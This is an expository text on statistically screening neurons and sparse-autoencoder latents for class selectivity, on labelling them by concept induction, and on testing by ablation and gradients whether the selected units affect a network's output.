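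The effect-size requirement removed many significant pairs in some datasets and almost none in others. In the cassava dataset, which has about 21,000 photographs, only 36% of the significant pairs reached a delta of 0.33. In WeedCrop, which has about 2,800, all but one of the 1,642 significant pairs did, probably because many comparisons had a very small group on one side. With eight patches in one group and hundreds in the other, delta has to be at least about 0.34 to be significant, so the effect-size requirement removes nothing.

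Dalal and colleagues set the ranges for each measurement using all the patches, including the held-out ones. This probably didn't inflate the results, because the ranges depend on the pictures and not on any channel's activations. More importantly, only the selected channels went through concept induction, so the 27% validation rate can't show whether the screen did better than choosing 50 channels per layer at random.

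The rate fell with depth, from an average of 40% in the earliest of the three layers to 27% in the next and 12% in the deepest. Part of this fall comes from the choice of measurements. The researchers asked a language model which types of measurement to test in each layer, and the two with the highest validation rates, edges and Gabor texture, were tested only in the earliest layers. But the rate also fell for one type of texture measurement that was tested at all three depths, from 55% to 47% and then 34%. Channels in deeper layers may respond more to objects, which these measurements can't describe.

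### Labels in ordinary words

Dalal, Sarker and colleagues had earlier used concept induction to label neurons with object names in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023). They trained a network to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets, and studied a layer of 64 neurons, too few to need a statistical screen. Fourteen neurons never fired on the 1,370 images. For each of the other 50, concept induction proposed a label from about two million Wikipedia categories, using lists of the objects in each image.

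All 50 labels scored above 0.96 on the original images for coverage, the program's own measure of fit. Coverage is the share of images that a label classifies correctly, counting both the images that strongly activate the neuron and those that barely do. But if 10 images activate a neuron strongly and 990 barely do, a label that fits none of the 1,000 images still scores 0.99. Neuron 60's label, "paper towels, jar", had a coverage of 0.999, yet none of the 87 new images for that label activated the neuron.

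To test the labels, the researchers searched Google Images for each one and downloaded up to 200 pictures. (SIEVE used generated pictures for the same purpose.) The first check used 80% of the pictures, and a label passed if at least 80% of those pictures activated its neuron. Twenty labels passed. The researchers used the other 20% of the pictures for a Mann-Whitney test, which compared each neuron's activations on pictures for its own label with those on pictures for the other labels. The table gives the results for six of the 20 neurons.

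| Neuron | Label | Active on pictures for the label | Active on other pictures | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Mountain, bushes | 100% | 25% | < 0.00001 |
| 1 | Crosswalk | 91% | 29% | < 0.00001 |
| 43 | Central reservation | 98% | 85% | < 0.00001 |
| 49 | Footboard, chain | 84% | 66% | 0.0049 |
| 18 | Slope | 91% | 69% | 0.0209 |
| 0 | Building | 81% | 73% | 0.0995 |

Nineteen of the 20 labels have a p-value below 0.05. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, the cut-off is 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and 17 labels pass. The labels for neurons 0, 18 and 49 fail.

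The first check is much less strict than the paper suggests. According to the paper, a picture counts as activating a neuron only if the activation reaches 80% of the neuron's maximum, a threshold of 8.72 for neuron 1. If 91% of the crosswalk pictures had reached that threshold, their mean activation would be at least 7.9, but the published mean is 4.17. The percentages make more sense if any activation above zero counts. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study, gives the same percentage for neuron 1 without mentioning the 8.72 threshold.

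The first check also doesn't use the pictures for other labels. Neuron 43 is active on 85% of those pictures, so it could have passed with many of those labels too. The Mann-Whitney test corrects for this by comparing activations on the label's pictures with activations on the others. Neuron 43 does well on that test because its activations are about twice as high on pictures of central reservations, with a mean of 7.43 compared with 3.71 on the other pictures.

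A label that passes both checks may still not be the best description. Many of the other labels were for objects in kitchens, bathrooms and bedrooms, so a neuron that responds to roads in general would also be more active on crosswalks than on most of the other pictures. Neuron 1 also responded to pictures without the crosswalk label, some of which came from searches for "central reservation" and "road, car". The researchers suspected that other parts of the road had triggered it.

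The researchers also tested the program's second choice of label for each neuron. Fourteen of these second choices passed the first check, and all 14 had a p-value below 0.05. Neuron 3 passed with both "night table" and "pillow", which suggests that it responds to bedrooms or to something common in them. For neuron 50, "night table" failed, with 66% of its pictures activating the neuron, while "pillow" passed with 99%. If the researchers had tested only the first choice, they would have concluded that neuron 50 had no clear label.

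### The same test with other data and other labels

*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* repeated the procedure with a different network and the SUN2012 dataset of scenes. Of 64 neurons, 32 passed the first check, and 29 of those had a p-value below 0.05. Correcting for 32 tests lowers the cut-off to about 0.0016, and 26 neurons pass. The paper compares its 32 neurons, counted before the significance test, with 19 in the original study, counted after it. The matching figures are 32 and 20 before the test, or 29 and 19 after it.

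Seven of the 32 labels refer to snowy mountains, one of the ten classes the network learned to recognise. The neurons with these labels may therefore reflect the network's classes more than any separate feature of the images. A researcher could test this by comparing the neurons' responses to snowy mountains, snowy streets and mountains in summer.

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues used the same test to compare labels from concept induction with labels from CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to match neurons with common English words. GPT-4 received lists of the objects in images that did and did not activate a neuron. With labels from CLIP-Dissect, eight neurons passed the first check, and all eight passed the Mann-Whitney test at 0.05. With labels from GPT-4, 27 neurons passed the first check, and 25 of those passed the Mann-Whitney test.

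Concept induction had 19 neurons at this point, fewer than GPT-4, but the researchers rated it higher, partly because its labels were more varied. Many neurons shared a label under the other methods, so GPT-4's passing neurons had only 12 different labels and CLIP-Dissect's had five. Which method looks better therefore depends on whether the aim is to describe the most neurons or find the most concepts.

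### Prediction from many units

In a separate test, Dalal and colleagues trained a classifier for each concept to predict whether a picture showed that concept, using the activations of all 64 neurons in the layer. They then measured its accuracy on pictures it hadn't seen. Linear classifiers averaged 91.5% for the 69 concepts from concept induction, 91.6% for the 22 from CLIP-Dissect and 87.6% for the 21 from GPT-4.

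These results confirm that the layer carries information about the concepts, but not that any particular neuron's label is correct. The test included concepts from labels that had failed the check on their own neuron, because the classifier can use the other 63 neurons.

The researchers argued that concept induction was at a disadvantage because it had supplied so many more concepts than CLIP-Dissect. They therefore took its 22 most accurately predicted concepts, which raised its average to 96.0%, and compared this with the average for all 22 concepts from CLIP-Dissect. This selection is circular because the same held-out pictures were used to choose the concepts and to score them. A fair comparison would choose the 22 concepts at random or by their accuracy on a third set of pictures.

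Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, combined a statistical filter with a test of prediction to look for neurons in the language model Llama 3 that help it predict a noun, verb, adjective or adverb as the next word. The version they used has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, 458,752 in total.

Many sentence openings allow more than one kind of word to follow. The researchers therefore asked another language model to complete each opening ten times, and kept only those where the original text and all ten completions continued with the same kind of word. They divided these openings into two parts and used the first to select neurons:

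1. For each opening, estimate how much each neuron contributed to the predicted next word, and list the top 5% in each layer (about 717 neurons).
2. For each kind of word, keep the 100 neurons in each layer that appear most often on these lists. This leaves at most 400 neurons per layer, or 12,800 in all.
3. Count how often each neuron appears for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and keep it if a chi-squared test on the four counts gives a p-value below 0.05.

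The researchers considered two versions of the chi-squared test. The goodness-of-fit test compares the four counts with the shares of the four kinds of word in the dataset. The test of independence also uses the number of openings for which the neuron was not on the list. The choice of test can change the result, as in this made-up example with 1,000 openings.

| Next word | Openings | Neuron on the list | Expected if unrelated |
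|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 400 | 340 | 320 |
| Verb | 300 | 230 | 240 |
| Adjective | 200 | 155 | 160 |
| Adverb | 100 | 75 | 80 |

The goodness-of-fit test gives a chi-squared total of 2.1 over the four rows and a p-value of 0.55. The test of independence adds the same calculation for the 200 openings where the neuron was not on the list, with expected counts of 80, 60, 40 and 20. This raises the total to 10.7 and lowers the p-value to 0.014.

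In general, the second total equals the first divided by the share of openings where the neuron is absent from the list, here 0.2. For a neuron that is on the list for only 2% of openings, the two versions give almost the same result. For a neuron that is usually on the list, goodness of fit is too cautious. Its formula assumes the 800 appearances could be split in any way among the four kinds of word, but a neuron can appear only once per opening, so the count for nouns can't exceed 400.

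Saki Norouzi and colleagues chose a goodness-of-fit test, which makes it harder for neurons that are usually on the list to pass. But the cut-off of 0.05 is lenient for 12,800 neurons, because about 640 would pass by chance if all were null. The selection is also circular, because the p-values come from the same counts they used to choose the neurons in step 2.

Using the second part of the data avoids this circularity. For each new opening, the researchers recorded which of the selected neurons were among the top 5%. For each layer, they trained a classifier on 80% of these records to predict the kind of word that came next, then tested it on the other 20%. They report that the selected neurons reliably predict the kind of word.

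This test is weaker than one that uses the neurons' activations, because computing how much a neuron contributed to the predicted word requires knowing which word the model predicted. The records given to the classifier therefore depend on the model's answer. A classifier that used only activations would show whether the neurons themselves carry the information.

The classifier tests the selected neurons as a group, so it can predict well even if many of them carry no class information. Saki Norouzi and colleagues could check the neurons individually by repeating the chi-squared test on the second part of the data, correcting for the number of neurons selected.

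## Whether selected units matter to the network's output

A unit can carry class information even if the network doesn't use it, or uses it but would give the same output without it. Suppose an image classifier has three units, A, B and C, each with an activation of 1 on every picture of a dog and 0 on everything else. The network adds A and B, outputs "dog" if the total is above 0.5, and gives C a weight of zero. All three units have an AUC of 1, so comparing their activations across classes can't show which ones affect the output. Setting C to zero changes nothing, because the network doesn't use it. The network does use A, and setting A to zero lowers the total on dogs from 2 to 1, but the output is still "dog" because of B. The output on dogs changes only if A and B are both set to zero.

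The result of an ablation therefore depends on what the researcher measures. A researcher would find that the network uses A by measuring the dog score, but not by measuring accuracy. Ablating A and B together ruins the classifier, but it wouldn't show whether a network could have learned to recognise dogs without units like them. To find that out, a researcher has to train another network.

### Ablating selective units one at a time

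In 2018, Morcos and colleagues tested whether a unit's selectivity index predicts how much removing the unit harms the network's performance. They used three image classifiers: a small network with two hidden layers for MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They set one unit at a time (a whole feature map in the convolutional networks) to zero on every test image and recorded the rise in the loss, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the correct labels.

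In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, so selectivity explained less than 1% of the variation in the damage ranks. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective maps tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective maps did no more damage than removing the others.

The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by ablating it can mislead when measured over a whole network, because depth affects both. Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity rose with depth and that ablation did more damage in early layers. This would produce a negative correlation even if the two were unrelated within every layer. When they analysed each layer of the CIFAR-10 network separately, most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none.

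Mutual information was also generally a poor predictor of damage when used in the same experiments, although the two were somewhat related in the earliest and latest layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

The damage also depends on the value that replaces the activation. In the CIFAR-10 network, fixing feature maps at their mean did clearly more damage than setting them to zero. This may be because many maps are already near zero on most images, so setting them to zero changes less.

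### Damage to a single class

Removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on one class while barely changing overall accuracy. Suppose a unit is active on only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and removing it lowers accuracy on that class from 80% to zero. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.08 percentage points. If removing an unselective unit lowers accuracy on every class by one point, overall accuracy also falls by one point, over 12 times as much. Averaging across classes can't explain the results for MNIST and CIFAR-10 so easily, because each has only ten classes, and the same loss in one of them would lower overall accuracy by eight points.

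Zhou and colleagues replied to the study later in 2018. According to *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), they showed that ablating a class-selective unit can lower accuracy for specific classes and raise it for others, often leaving overall accuracy about the same. For example, a network without its husky unit might mistake 15 more huskies for wolves but correctly recognise 12 wolves that it used to mistake for huskies. In a test set of 50,000 images, the net loss of three would barely change overall accuracy.

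However, the class whose accuracy fell was not always the one for which the unit was selective. To learn what a shortlisted unit does for the network, a researcher should therefore measure accuracy for each class. Picking the class with the largest drop out of 1,000 is circular selection, unless the researcher then checks the drop on other images.

Redundancy is a separate problem, as units A and B show. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Amjad and colleagues confirmed the 2018 result when they ablated single units, but selectivity appeared beneficial when they ablated units cumulatively. Results for language models were also mixed. Dalvi and colleagues found that ablating units selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones, but when Donnelly and Roegiest ablated a well-known sentiment neuron, the effects on performance were equivocal.

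### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos controlled selectivity during training instead of ablating units. They added the network's average selectivity index, multiplied by an adjustable constant, to the loss that training minimises. The sign of the constant determined whether training lowered or raised selectivity. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective, and trained 20 networks from different random starting points for each setting.

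ResNet18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, rose from 51.6% to 53.6% as its mean selectivity index fell from 0.35 to 0.22. At an index of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without any intervention, and it fell when the index dropped below about 0.10.

Reducing class selectivity did not improve ResNet20's accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Leavitt and Morcos could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy. Reducing it by a factor of about 20, nearly to zero, lowered accuracy by about 2%. In a third network, similar to VGG16, a fivefold reduction lowered accuracy by 0.5%.

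Increasing selectivity was harmful at every strength tested. In ResNet18, even the weakest setting lowered accuracy significantly, and the strongest reduced it to about 25%.

A network could have a low penalty while combinations of its units are still selective. Suppose one unit has an activation of 3 on dogs and 2 on everything else, and another always has an activation of 2. Their selectivity indices are 0.2 and 0, but the first minus the second is 1 on dogs and 0 on everything else, which is perfectly selective. The next layer can easily compute this difference.

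To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so selectivity had not all shifted from individual units to combinations. But the maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, so these layers could still supply highly selective combinations to the output even though their individual units had become less selective.

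The experiment shows that these networks can learn their tasks without highly selective single units. The penalised networks learned different solutions, though, so an ordinary network may still use the selective units it has. Units with low selectivity can also carry class information, since the penalised networks still classified the images. Screening with a selectivity index can therefore find few units even in a network that works well.

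### Selective units at the start of training

It is puzzling that networks learn selective units if they don't need them. To find out why, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training images) and measured selectivity after each one. Selectivity rose sharply in all four blocks of layers during the first epoch. It then fell quickly in the first three blocks over the next few epochs, but stayed high in the last block.

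They also ablated units cumulatively at different stages of training, starting with the most selective. In two of the first three blocks, this clearly did more damage in the early epochs than later, but even then, ablating units in random order did more. The exception was the last block, where the most selective units mattered more than random ones throughout training.

Ranadive and colleagues then applied the penalty on selectivity to the first three blocks. A strong penalty from the start of training lowered the final accuracy considerably, but starting the same penalty after any of the first five epochs had almost no effect. They concluded that selective units help the network in the first epoch, and that those in the early and middle layers of a trained network are mostly remnants of that epoch.

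The evidence on timing is convincing, but the reason for it is less certain. A weak penalty on selectivity made little difference even when applied from the start, and only strong suppression did harm. A penalty that strong might disrupt a network with random weights in other ways, so an equally strong penalty on an unrelated property would be a useful control. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that early and late layers behave so similarly at first that late layers can reuse simple class signals from early ones, but they do not establish the mechanism.

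Selective units may therefore be necessary for a network to learn well but matter little afterwards. Selective units in the last block are also more likely to affect the output than equally selective units in earlier blocks.

### Why observed activations don't determine the effect of an edit

Researchers often want to change a model's behaviour with the units they select, for example by ablating a latent or by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved that the scores used to discover latents cannot, in general, predict the effects of such edits, however many times the researcher records the same kinds of activation.

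Suppose a layer has only two units, which are always equal in the data. The observed activations are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the outputs are 0, 1 and 2. At least three formulas fit these observations perfectly. An edit then adds 1 to the first unit only, which changes (1, 1) to (2, 1).

| Formula for the output | Outputs on the observed data | Output at (2, 1) | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
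| First unit | 0, 1, 2 | 2 | +1 |
| Second unit | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Twice the second unit minus the first | 0, 1, 2 | 0 | −1 |

Every statistic computed from the observed activations and either the outputs or the class labels, such as a correlation, an AUC or a p-value, is the same for all three formulas. But the edit raises the output under one formula, leaves it unchanged under another and lowers it under the third. Because the units are always equal in the data, adding any multiple of their difference to a formula leaves the observed outputs unchanged, so the effect of the edit could be any number.

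The general proof works the same way. If an edit changes the activations by an amount that is not a linear combination of the differences between observed activations, there are functions that give the same outputs for every observed activation but different outputs after the edit.

At (2, 1), each unit has a value it takes in the data, and only the combination is new. Moving a unit outside its observed range is a different kind of edit. Moving (2, 2) to (3, 3) does this to both units, but it follows the observed line, so the proof doesn't apply. All three formulas predict a rise of 1 for that edit, although a curved function could behave differently beyond the data.

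In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, almost every edit was problematic because it lay mostly outside the directions in which the observed activations differed. They compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. Each group had at most 11 prompts, whose activations can differ in at most ten directions, but the models represent each token with 768 to 4,096 numbers. Measured by length, over 99.9% of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed directions.

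The figure is this high partly because the groups are small. For ordinary neurons in a layer of 4,096 units, the activations from 500 images vary in at most 499 directions, so changing one unit alone will usually move the activations outside those directions. With 50,000 varied images, the activations could cover every direction, and the formal result would no longer apply. The researcher would still have to assume something about how the output behaves between and beyond the observed points.

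Access to the model removes the need for such assumptions. One backward pass per prompt computes the gradient, which gives the output's rate of change in every direction at a given activation, including directions that never occur in the data. Multiplying the gradient by the edit and averaging over prompts gives the predicted effect, which Guo and colleagues call the intervention attribution.

### Gradients and probes compared with real edits

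Guo and colleagues tested this prediction on four language models (GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B), each with a sparse autoencoder at one layer. They took prompts from 11 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, giving an antonym or subtracting two numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and 1,755 others to test the predictions. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer.

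For comparison, they probed each latent by fitting a straight line that relates its score at the last token to the output. The slope gives a predicted change in the output for any edit to the latent. For most of the tests, they chose latents with FDFI, a measure of importance that allows for correlations between latents.

A top-ranked latent can have less effect on the output than one ranked much lower. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language spoken in Turkey. Ablating the latent that FDFI ranked first for this task changed the probability to 0.353, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so any general conclusion has to rest on the full set of ablations. The table gives the share of non-zero effects whose sign each method predicted correctly, and the average error in standard deviations of the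 output.

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe scores below chance because a prediction of no change counts as a wrong sign. The probe uses only the last token, so it predicts no change whenever the latent is inactive there, even if ablation removes the latent from earlier tokens. The published counts allow a fairer comparison, limited to the 331 cases in which both methods predicted an average effect clearly different from zero. Their signs agreed in 217 of these cases (66%), which is better than chance but still a poor guide to whether an edit will raise or lower the output.

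Including every token in the probe's input doesn't solve the problem. When Guo and colleagues fitted probes to a latent's average over the whole prompt, the predictions were rarely zero, but 16% to 54% of them, depending on the model and the type of average, had the opposite sign to the gradient.

Probes also greatly overestimated the effects of steering. Among latents chosen for their large slopes, the probe's slope was typically 130 to 400 times the effect per unit of steering. The gradient was almost exact for all 380 of these latents when the steps were very small. This is true almost by definition, so larger steps are more informative. With steps as large as a latent's highest activation, the gradient still had the right sign in 93% to 98% of cases. At five times that size, it was off by more than half for 39% to 74% of latents.

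### Why the predictions differ

Guo and colleagues show that the gap between the two predictions has exactly three parts. One comes from curvature. If the output is *x*³ and the observed activations are −1 and 1, the line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both. Another arises when the probe's estimate of a latent's effect includes the effect of something that varies with it, as in the example with two equal units.

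Ablation changes an activation more on some prompts than on others. If the model is also more sensitive on the prompts with larger changes, multiplying the average change by the average sensitivity gives the wrong answer. In the paper's example, the output is *x*²/4 and the activation is 0 on one prompt and 2 on the other. The probe predicts that ablation will change the output by −0.5 on average, while the gradient predicts −1.

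In this case, the probe's prediction is correct for the actual ablation. The output stays at 0 on one prompt and falls from 1 to 0 on the other, an average change of −0.5. The gradient overestimates the fall because the curve flattens as the activation approaches zero. Gradients are therefore useful for deciding which edits to try, but a researcher still has to carry out the edit at its intended size.

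### Selecting latents by their predicted effect

Guo and colleagues also tested whether gradients choose better latents to edit. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, they selected up to ten latents by each of six rules, ablated each set on prompts that the gradient rule had not used, and measured the average change in the output, ignoring its sign. In all 28 combinations, the latents chosen by gradient had a larger effect than those chosen by correlation, Mann-Whitney test or probe slope. They had a larger effect than those chosen by the difference between class means in 24 combinations.

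Against FDFI, they had the larger effect in 23 combinations, but the average advantage was too uncertain to rule out no difference, and on Gemma-2-2B the FDFI sets did better on average. The test also favours the gradient rule, which is designed to find sets with a large effect on the output, while the other rules are designed to find an association. A large effect isn't always desirable, because a researcher trying to remove one behaviour may prefer a smaller edit that leaves other answers unchanged.

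### When this limits a screen

A statistical screen can't show which units are worth editing to change a model's output. Suppose a researcher wants to stop a model from writing insults and selects the 20 latents with the highest AUC for insulting text. Ablating them could reduce insults, increase them or have no effect, and the AUC doesn't show which, even with a stricter p-value threshold. Knockoff selection has the same limit because it also uses only activations and labels. The researcher can compute gradients for the 20 latents and then ablate the most promising ones on new prompts. Computing gradients for all the latents is better still, because one with a modest AUC may have a larger effect.

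Units that carry information about a class can be useful even if they don't affect the network's output. For example, a latent that reliably separates insulting from polite text is useful for detecting insults. Screening for such units can also show a researcher which layers contain information about a class, or provide a shortlist of units to inspect.

A unit's effect on the output doesn't show whether it distinguishes between classes. For example, a unit with the same high activation on every input has an AUC of 0.5 for any class, but setting it to zero could worsen every answer the network gives.
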